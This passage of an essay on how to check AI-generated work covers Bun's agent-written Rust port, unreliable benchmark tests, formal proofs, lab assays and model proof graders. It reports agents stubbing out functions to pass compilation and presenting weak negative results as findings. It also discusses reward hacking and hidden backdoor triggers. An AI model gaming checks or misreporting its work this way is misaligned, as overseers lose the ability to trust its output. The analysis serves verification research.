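Sumner mostly reviewed the process. He watched the agents' output for problems, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust, and compared a lot of the code side by side. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running. That was sensible, because agents told to make the code compile had earlier replaced some functions with empty stubs. He told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification, and the stubs stopped within hours.

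The AI reviewers also caught faults that the compiler had missed. In one, the code used a library to schedule the closing of a connection, then immediately freed memory that the library still needed. A test might pass or fail on such code depending on timing, but someone who knows the library can spot the mistake by reading the code. So even this port, the best example of judging by execution, involved a good deal of reading, most of it by machines.

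### What turned up after the merge

Sumner merged the code on 14 May. According to wiggels-dev's *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior* (2026), somebody opened a public issue the next day complaining that the code failed "even the most basic miri checks". Miri is a tool that runs Rust code and checks for undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the language leaves open. Rust guarantees that ordinary "safe" code never does this. Inside blocks marked `unsafe`, the compiler no longer ensures this, so the programmer must. According to the issue, even safe code in the port could trigger undefined behaviour.

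Ordinary tests have trouble finding this kind of fault because the compiled program often works correctly until somebody changes the compiler or calls the function in a new way. Changelog's *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) reports that three days after the merge, Bun's developers added Miri checks for part of the code and fixed a serious fault in how it shared memory. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) reports that in the same week they patched 36 security issues that an attacker could have reached. Some of those may predate the port.

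A week after the merge, the AI-generated Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 uses of `unsafe` and estimated that about 9,300 of them could become safe code. Its first repair step was to fix safe functions that were "wrong today". Miri cannot show that none are left. According to Rust's documentation, Miri cannot ensure that code is sound, because soundness concerns every safe program that might call the code, and Miri checks only the runs it performs.

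By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust version. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. In one case, a debugging check also updated a list of files. Zig runs such checks in every build, but Rust removes them from the version that users get, so the list wasn't updated and a feature for web developers sometimes failed. In another case, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects hit but evidently no test had.

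Nineteen regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust is one per 41,000 lines. That rate is impressive if the count is close to complete, but the count includes only faults that somebody noticed. The team has since run Bun's parsers, the parts that read files, 100 billion times on generated input, which led to about 15 fixes.

The port has also held up in use. Prisma, which makes database tools, found that the port behaved better than the stable Zig release under the conditions Prisma cared about. It warned, though, that people still had to audit the unsafe code and rework the translation in pieces small enough to reason about. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has included the Rust version since 17 June. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" the change, apart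 from a faster start on Linux.

### Why a new system has no such reference

In a port, the old, working program fully defines what the new one should do. When a test fails, the team can look to the old program for the correct behaviour. When the Rust version crashed on a text of odd length that the Zig version had silently accepted, the team restored the Zig behaviour without having to debate the ideal behaviour.

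Bun's million checks had also built up over five years of development. A new system of the same size starts with none, and somebody has to decide what it should do in each case before writing a test for it. If developers ask a model to write both the code and the tests, the same misreading of the request can end up in both, and the wrong code passes. Model-written tests can also reject correct code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which tests that language models wrote to repair weak benchmarks were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the known correct solution.

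Some new systems can be tested against an existing reference. Bun aims to replace Node.js, the older standard tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, so its developers can use Node's own tests. Bun's release notes for version 1.4 report 1,517 more of them. Anyone building a new database, compiler or file format reader for an existing standard has a similar reference. Products that do something nobody has done before lack one, as do new features of old products.

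A reference can also be wrong. Bun 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version, and a strict comparison of the two would have reported some of those fixes as failures. The agents copied at least one old off-by-one error into the Rust code.

### Tests that accept wrong programs and reject right ones

Coding benchmarks judge programs by running tests on them, and studies of these benchmarks have measured how often the tests mislead. The earliest well-known case is HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Many programs had passed only because the original tests left out the inputs on which they failed.

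Adding tests doesn't always make a verifier better. On MBPP, a similar set of exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of model-written samples that a larger suite rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong. The larger suite had falsely rejected the rest. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) notes that a finite set of tests doesn't establish that a program is correct on every input.

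SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source projects, is closer to ordinary programming. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and its patch must pass tests that came with the developers' own fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that passed the tests with a known-incorrect patch on 28.5% of sampled tasks.

The opposite error, rejecting a working solution, is also common. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. Useful Machines reports that 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had material faults in the tests or the problem description, and that some tests rejected working solutions. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, it was more likely to find tests that reject good patches than tests that accept bad ones. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*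 (2026), OpenAI also said that the tasks were increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen them in training, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, which left 200 tasks marked as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some tests required the exact class names that the original developers had chosen, which a model could only guess or remember.

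OpenAI found that some tests require details that the task never mentions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Either the tests for those tasks were too lenient, or the model guessed or remembered requirements that the tasks didn't state.

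According to OpenAI, much of this is because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them to define a correct solution in general. A suite like Bun's is better because its developers meant it to describe the whole program. But most of the code that AI systems write goes into projects whose tests are more like the ones OpenAI audited.

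### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people responsible for the code. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three Python projects, which The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They would have turned down about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR also had them judge human-written changes and adjusted for the inconsistency. According to daily.dev, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

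In terms of the formula for accepted outputs, only about half of what this verifier accepted was good enough, if the standard is a maintainer's approval. Whether that is the right standard depends on why the maintainers rejected a change. Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else, so they were clearly false positives. Others worked, but the maintainers disliked the quality of the code. Someone who believes only behaviour matters can dismiss those rejections, at least for a program that nobody will modify again.

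Most programs do change, though. The next developer, human or AI, has to find the right place for a new feature and avoid breaking the old ones, and tests of the program's current behaviour don't measure how easy that will be. Sumner kept the Rust close to the Zig so that his team could still find their way around it, and put off making it more idiomatic until after the release.

An earlier METR experiment found an even wider gap. *Research Update* (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but none of the changes METR then reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests, poor formatting and poor general code quality.

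Both results probably overstate the problem for current systems. The agents date from 2025 or before, and in the larger study they couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR explicitly says it does not treat that study's result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Formatting complaints are also easy to fix, since software can check formatting. The same study has weaker evidence that maintainers' assessments of the changes were improving more slowly than test results, which would matter more if it holds up.

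Maintainers' judgement also does not scale to changes as large as the Bun port. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read its million lines once, and by then the code would have changed. Sumner instead sampled the code and checked that the AI reviewers were doing their job. That is reasonable, but reviewers built on the same model as the author are likely to miss some of the same faults, and his account gives no estimate of how many they missed.

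### Proofs about programs

A proof can cover every input, which no amount of testing can do. It needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do. For any list given to `dedupe`, the output must have no repeats, contain every item in the input and nothing else, and keep the items in the order in which they first appear. The faulty version does not meet the last requirement.

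Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, let a programmer write the specification beside the code. For each loop, the programmer adds an invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass. A correct `dedupe` might go through the list and add each item that isn't already in the output. Its invariant is that the output so far is the right answer for the items read so far. This holds at the start, when both are empty. The tool then has to show that each pass preserves the invariant, which an automatic solver usually does. When the loop ends, the program has read every item, so the output is right for the whole list. In Lean, the author writes the argument out as a proof, and the kernel checks it.

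People have proved whole systems correct this way, but it takes a lot of work. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, never do anything the specification forbids, provided that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code work as assumed. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the project took around 20 person-years. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers on random programs. They found hundreds of bugs in the other compilers, but the only faults they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

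AI systems reduce the work of writing a proof more than the work of specifying what to prove. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a proof about the Zig version of Bun would need about 12 million lines. That would have been absurd a few years ago, but it is slightly less than the Lean code that Claude agents wrote in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. (The ratio may well get worse for larger programs, and Bun's code is messier than seL4's.) Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a line or two to state, but seL4's specification was nearly 5,000 lines, more than half the length of the C code. At the same ratio, Bun's would be about 300,000 lines, and somebody would have to confirm that they describe the tool its users want.

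Recent projects have therefore mostly chosen software with a short specification or an existing reference. The Rust-to-Lean pipeline of Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero handles cryptographic programs, whose functions usually have compact mathematical definitions. Amazon Web Services spent four years using Dafny to rewrite the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud, and put the new engine into service in 2024. Its engineers proved that the new engine met its specification. They also compared it with the old engine on an enormous number of real requests, because the proof could not show whether the specification matched what customers already relied on.

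Nobody knows how to specify some of what people want from software, such as a helpful error message or a web page that looks right. Speed is easy to measure but hard to prove, because it depends on the machine and the workload. One of the 19 Bun regressions made a menu print "oxfmtr" instead of the package name "oxfmt". A specification could have ruled this out only if its author had thought to describe how package names interact with colour codes.

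### Whether layers of checks are enough

Most engineers would reply that no single method has to be enough on its own. A team can test everything, prove the small parts where failure would be worst, release to a few users first, and watch for problems. Bun followed much of this pattern, though without the proofs. Sumner stresses that merging the new version was separate from releasing it. It went first to volunteers and a few products, while Miri, generated input and repeated security reviews found faults that the original test suite had missed.

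For software like Bun, this reply is largely right, and the record of the port supports it. Users notice a crash or a garbled menu and report it, and the team ships a fix. Some users lost an afternoon to the regressions. Requiring a person to read every line first would have delayed the 128 bug fixes by months, and readers would probably have missed some of the 19 regressions anyway.

This approach is weaker where a failure is silent or permanent. Monitoring works only if somebody can recognise a bad outcome, and a stolen password or a slowly corrupted database may go unnoticed for a long time. Releasing a fix afterwards does not make a stolen password secret again. Layers of checking also protect less if they share a source of error. If one model misunderstood the task and then wrote the code, the tests and the specification, all three can be consistent and still be wrong.

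Random testing helps least when the author of the code might be hiding something. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such numbers, so 100 billion random trials would have roughly a one in 180 million chance of hitting the right one. The program would almost certainly pass every test and run normally for years. A complete proof about the affected component would rule out such a trigger, and a careful reader might spot it. If nobody has reason to trust the code's author, the parts that handle money, passwords or permissions still need a proof or a careful reading, however well the program runs.

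## Experiment as the judge of new scientific claims

A laboratory can settle claims about the physical world by measurement, without a specification or an older program to compare with. In one open competition, for example, teams submitted 245 designs for protein binders, which are small proteins designed to stick to a chosen target. The target was a human protein called RBX1, and 9 of the designs bound to it. The entrants presumably had reasons to believe that each design would bind, and no expert could have picked out the 9 by reading the sequences.

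A measurement, like a test result, doesn't depend on how convincing the designer's case looks, and it can show that even leading experts are wrong. In 1982 Dan Shechtman recorded a diffraction pattern from a metal alloy with a symmetry that crystallographers thought impossible. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, rejected Shechtman's interpretation for years. Other laboratories kept getting the same patterns, and Shechtman won a Nobel prize in 2011.

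### Blind prediction

Measurements are slow, but a prediction can be checked quickly if someone has already made the measurement and kept the result secret. CASP, a competition in predicting the shapes of proteins, has worked this way every two years since 1994. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and finding its shape by experiment can take months or years.

1. The organisers ask laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, to hold back the result.
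2. They publish only the sequence of amino acids.
3. Teams submit predicted shapes before a deadline.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure.

The main score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions when the predicted shape is laid over the measured one (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom). If the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is about 84. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers treated a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. When one laboratory compared AlphaFold's prediction with its own structure, it found that it had misread its experimental data at one amino acid.

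People could score AlphaFold's predictions without understanding how it reached them. Its developers trained it mainly on protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. The training signal therefore didn't depend on expert judgement and wasn't limited by it, although the data included experimenters' mistakes.

Blind prediction also works for questions that no expert can answer from the data alone. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test built on real biological datasets. One task is to identify which gene the experimenters disabled. They know the answer because they disabled it. According to Tokenfeed's *claude now matches human experts at bioinformatics per anthropic*, a summary of that post, the test has 99 questions, including 23 that none of the experts consulted could answer.

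The method covers only questions that somebody has already answered, and it fails if the answer is in the training data. A high score is an average over the cases tested, so it is weaker evidence about a protein unlike any of them.

### What a positive result establishes

Some scientific and mathematical proposals can be scored by a computer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for programs with high scores. It gives a language model some of the best programs from its library and prompts it for a change. An evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, then AlphaEvolve adds promising programs to the library and repeats the cycle. One problem it worked on was to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. The evaluator can verify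 this arrangement by checking the distances between the spheres, which proves that 593 is possible but doesn't rule out a larger number.

A high score from a simulator is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a solution works in the simulator. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers by testing candidate rules on a simulation of past workloads. Google still had to run the rule in its data centres to learn that it recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

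A laboratory assay, a standard test of one property, shows that a particular sample had that property under particular conditions. A protein that binds its target on a sensor may still bind somewhere other than where its designer intended, or do nothing useful in a cell.

Explanations are the hardest claims to judge by experiment, because several mechanisms can predict the same result. Suppose a biologist gives a proposed mechanism a 20% chance of being right, and an experiment gives the result it predicts with probability 0.9. If the rival explanations would produce that result with probability 0.6, seeing it raises the mechanism's chance of being right to only 27%. If they would produce it with probability 0.05, the chance rises to 82%. Somebody still has to think of the rivals and find an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, because measurement can't do either.

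### One thousand candidates

Laboratories often test many candidates of which few are any good. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate molecules really bind, and that an assay detects 90% of real binders but also gives a positive result for 5% of the others. A second assay with the same error rates then retests everything that passed. Suppose also that each label, meaning one measured result, costs $200 and that each batch takes three weeks. (These prices are assumptions, and real ones vary enormously.)

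| Stage | Candidates tested | Real binders that pass | False hits that pass | Share of passes that are real | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assay | 1,000 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | $200,000 |
| Second assay | 58.5 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% | $11,700 |

After six weeks and about $212,000, the laboratory has ten or eleven candidates, of which eight are real binders, at about $26,000 per real binder. The share of real binders after each assay matches what the formula for accepted outputs gives for one check and then for two independent checks. The second assay is cheap because it tests only the candidates that passed the first, and skipping it would cost more than it saved.

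If the two assays shared some errors, so that 30% of the false hits from the first also passed the second because they stick to anything, about 15 false hits would remain and only 35% of the final list would be real. Better candidates help more than better assays. If 27% of the original 1,000 candidates were real, 87% of those that passed the first assay would be real, at a cost of about $820 per real hit.

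### Protein binders designed by Claude

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a campaign at Anthropic in which Claude designed proteins to bind 16 targets. People chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to running a design campaign. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design tools and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured binding, without knowing which model had designed a protein or how it ranked. Of 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%. For RBX1, 28 of 90 designs bound.

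The measurements needed careful reading. The two laboratories used different formats and agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. One laboratory reported a weak binder, but the signal was a square step, which is typical of a change in the liquid rather than of two proteins joining and separating. The other obtained good-looking fits for a design that also produced the signal with an unrelated protein. Comparing the laboratories' results and running controls caught both problems.

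A second laboratory didn't help with one target, because the protein clumped together and stuck to the sensors in both formats. Shanehsazzadeh excluded all 120 designs for that target. This is the kind of shared error discussed with the arithmetic above, and it was obvious here, but a subtler one could have been mistaken for agreement.

Claude's own scores would not have adequately replaced the laboratories. They ranked binders nearer the top, and 49% of the top-ranked designs bound. But the scores barely separated the three least successful targets, with medians of 0.68 to 0.70, from two successful ones, with medians of 0.72. For one of those three least successful targets, none of the 90 designs bound.

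The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* notes that Anthropic itself reported these results and supplied the figure of 10 to 15% for the field's typical hit rate. The comparison with the RBX1 competition is loose because Claude's reading list included the competition's results. The evidence that hundreds of the designs bind is still strong, because the laboratories measured binding blind and Anthropic released the data. The campaign did not determine the structure of any design bound to its target, so the binding sites are still predictions.

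### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a much less settled finding. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how Claude agents searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked 20 candidates from more than 200,000 enzymes. One agent noticed that, in very large viruses that infect bacteria, such an enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

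The enzyme was already known, as Goel points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026). The claimed discovery was the arrangement around it. The laboratory evidence is that infected bacteria make a lot of RNA from the repeats, in separate short pieces. That fits a system guided by many different RNAs, but other explanations could also fit. At the time of the announcement, nobody knew what ART does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. By contrast, Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes an AI-designed enzyme that binds and cuts DNA, which is direct evidence of function.

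Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude. Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

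Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's unpublished work.

Experiments on viruses cannot settle the part of the dispute about where the idea came from. Training records and the agents' logs are better evidence for that. If Mestre's account of his own work is right, the biological pattern is more credible because two groups found it. But The Insider says his group found the RNAs in the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI located, so a fault in that data would affect both findings.

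### The A-Lab dispute

In the ART case, people ran the experiments and could argue about what the results meant. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automated the interpretation as well. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray diffraction patterns, and software used each pattern to identify the compounds present. In November 2023, its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days.

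Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues examined the diffraction patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Their main objection was that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered crystal structures. A computer may predict a new compound in which two metals each have their own fixed positions, while a known compound has the same metals scattered at random over those positions. The two compounds can give nearly identical diffraction patterns, apart from a few weak extra peaks in the ordered version.

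Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a human could analyse the patterns more carefully and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, but it only weakly supports the claim to new materials. The critics accepted the patterns but disputed the software's analysis of them. If that analysis had been used as a training reward, the policy would have learned to propose ordered versions of known materials.

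### Choosing what to measure

Even when measurements are reliable, someone has to decide which ones would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do this. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing power for experiments. As in blind prediction, the human answers existed but the agents could not look them up. But a research paper can't be scored by its distance from another paper, so the original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

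The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dropped them after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both used less than half of their credits.

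The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. Anonymous conference review isn't clearly better, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading conference disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar faults. Newer models may well do better, and the team plans to test some. But the agents in this study lacked the skill to judge which result would settle the question, even though they could run as many experiments as their budget allowed.

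### Claims that must wait, and slow rewards

For some claims, the deciding experiment takes decades or can't be done at all. Nobody can quickly measure whether a drug taken at 40 prevents dementia at 80, or rerun a country's history under a different policy. Researchers often measure a proxy that responds sooner, but the proxy can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

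Models can also generate testable claims faster than laboratories can test them. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that nobody had run any of the laboratory experiments their agents proposed in one field. Robots may eventually help laboratories test claims faster, but Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robotics and automation "aren't really close" to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does.

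Slow measurements are difficult to use directly as a training reward. Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates, each based on a batch of 1,000 measured outputs. At the assumed $200 per output and three weeks per batch, the run would cost $200 million and take 58 years. Developers can cut the number of updates, but a policy that learns from a few large batches has few chances to correct its mistakes. Many rewards based on the first assay alone would also be wrong. In the example with 1% real binders, 85% of the candidates that pass it are false hits, so a developer should wait for the second assay before rewarding any of them.

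The practical alternative is to train a fast predictor on past measurements, use its score as the reward, and test a sample of outputs in the laboratory. This brings back the risk of reward hacking, because the policy is now rewarded for a predicted result rather than a measured one. In the binder campaign, designs with higher scores were more likely to bind, but among those that did bind, the correlation between score and binding strength was only 0.16. A policy trained extensively on that score could keep raising it without making binders any stronger. The developer would find out only from new measurements, so the laboratory has to keep testing designs from the latest version of the policy.

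## Splitting the work into steps that can be checked

Many arguments can't be run like a program or tested in a laboratory, and translating them into Lean may take too much work. But a reader can often judge one part of such an argument without being able to judge the whole. If every step of a proof follows from what came before, the conclusion is true even if no single person has understood the entire proof. Checking a 500-step proof at ten minutes a step would take about 83 hours. A developer could divide that work among many people of modest expertise, or leave most of it to AI systems and have people check only the steps on which the systems disagree. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, so the method can be used on questions that have no answer key.

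Formal proof relies on the same principle, with a kernel checking each step. When the steps are written in ordinary language, a person or a model checks them and makes mistakes, so the case for splitting up the work depends on how often the checker misses a false step and whether more checking helps.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

A model rewarded for its final answers can get full reward for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Process supervision* rewards the individual steps instead. The best-known early demonstration is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People read model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and labelled each step as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first bad one. The team used about 800,000 of these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each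 step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.99 each scores 0.90, which falls to 0.27 if one step drops to 0.3.

The researchers then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and let the reward model choose one. It chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers used the scores only to select among finished solutions, not to train the policy. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in this dataset are wrong, so people make many mistakes even when they judge one step at a time.

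Step labels cost much more when only specialists can supply them. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, wanted a process reward model for questions such as whether switching off one gene in a liver cell line changes the activity of another. They had 351,000 chains of reasoning and no realistic way to get biologists to label the steps, so they produced labels automatically. Language models judged each step. Other models continued the reasoning several times from that step, and this counted in the step's favour if at least half of the continuations reached the known answer. A majority vote over all these verdicts set the label.

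This labelling method only works if somebody already knows the final answer. Even the language models used as judges were given that answer. A bad step can also score well when the continuations recover from it or guess right on a yes-or-no question. Automatic step labels can therefore improve reasoning on questions that people have answered, but they can't establish whether an answer to an unsolved question is correct.

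### Models that grade and repair their own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to remove the need for a known answer. They observe that people can find faults in a proof without having a correct one to compare it with, and they trained a model to do the same:

1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier learned to write a list of faults and a score, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
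2. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Experts therefore graded the verifier's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to check whether each reported fault exists and justifies the score.
3. A generator learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score supplied 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect earns nothing.
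4. As the generator improved, single readings by the verifier missed more faults. The developers ran many readings of each new proof and had the meta-verifier vote on the faults they reported. If enough of the harshest reports survived, the proof got their score, and if no reported fault survived, it got a 1. Unclear cases were discarded or went to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with experts. They also report that the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the second step, but the meta-verifier itself assigned those scores.

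For hard problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best using the faults it had found. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

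Other groups have built on this design. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes how a much smaller model learned to write proofs from a grader that applies a marking scheme. The grader has to agree with human marks and be fast, since training can't continue until the proofs are graded. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes the system that Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered in the 2026 Olympiad, which was built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It used no proof assistant or other outside tools. Two of the versions each read every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if all 16 readings gave it full marks.

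The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold medal threshold. On four problems, the search had found a proof that passed all 16 readings, and each of those proofs got full marks. On the other two, no proof passed before the deadline, so the system submitted its highest-ranked attempts and got one point for each. The graders had no part in building the system, so this is encouraging evidence, though it comes from only six problems.

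### How often model graders are wrong

In the same contest, the system's average marks implied a total of about 32, which was two points too high because it gave too much credit on the two failed problems. After the contest, a jury of three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) made the same mistake, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot.

They measured their verifiers' errors on 300 further proofs. The table converts these results into true and false positive rates, then uses the formula for accepted outputs to calculate how many accepted proofs would be correct. "Half" and "1 in 100" are assumed shares of correct proofs before checking.

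| Rule for accepting a proof | TPR | FPR | Accepted proofs that are correct (half) | Accepted proofs that are correct (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-release version, 8 of 8 readings | 77% | 31.6% | 71% | 2% |
| Two specialist versions, 12 of 16 | 69% | 25.4% | 73% | 3% |
| Two specialist versions, 14 of 16 | 41% | 17.0% | 70% | 2% |
| Two specialist versions, 16 of 16 | 19% | 1.1% | 94% | 15% |

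Only unanimity gave a low false positive rate, and it rejected four out of five correct proofs. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a search, since a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can improve it, while a wrongly accepted one ends the search. These rates are rough because the 300 proofs included unusually many hard and convincing ones. The three-model jury also decided which proofs were correct, so any mistake it shared with the verifiers doesn't appear in the table.

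One of the 25 accepted proofs assumed a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. The three versions of Nemotron had graded it 24 times in total and given it full marks every time.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 48 flawed solutions with marks from 0 to 7, made by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and larger disagreements count more. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. None of the models reached 0.70 with the experts, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, as would be the case for an unsolved problem, the best model reached 0.53.

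That result doesn't mean the models missed about half of the errors. Whether to deduct one point or three for a gap is partly a matter of convention, and the two experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time. Stronger models now exist, but the important finding is that the models did worse without a reference solution, since checking steps was meant to remove the need for one.

### One false step in 500

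The obvious response to an unreliable checker is to use several. Suppose exactly one of a proof's 500 steps is false, and a checker who reads the whole proof detects it with probability d. If k checkers make their mistakes independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)^k. With d = 0.7, one checker misses the false step 30% of the time, two both miss it 9% of the time, and all nine of a group of nine miss it about once in 50,000 proofs.

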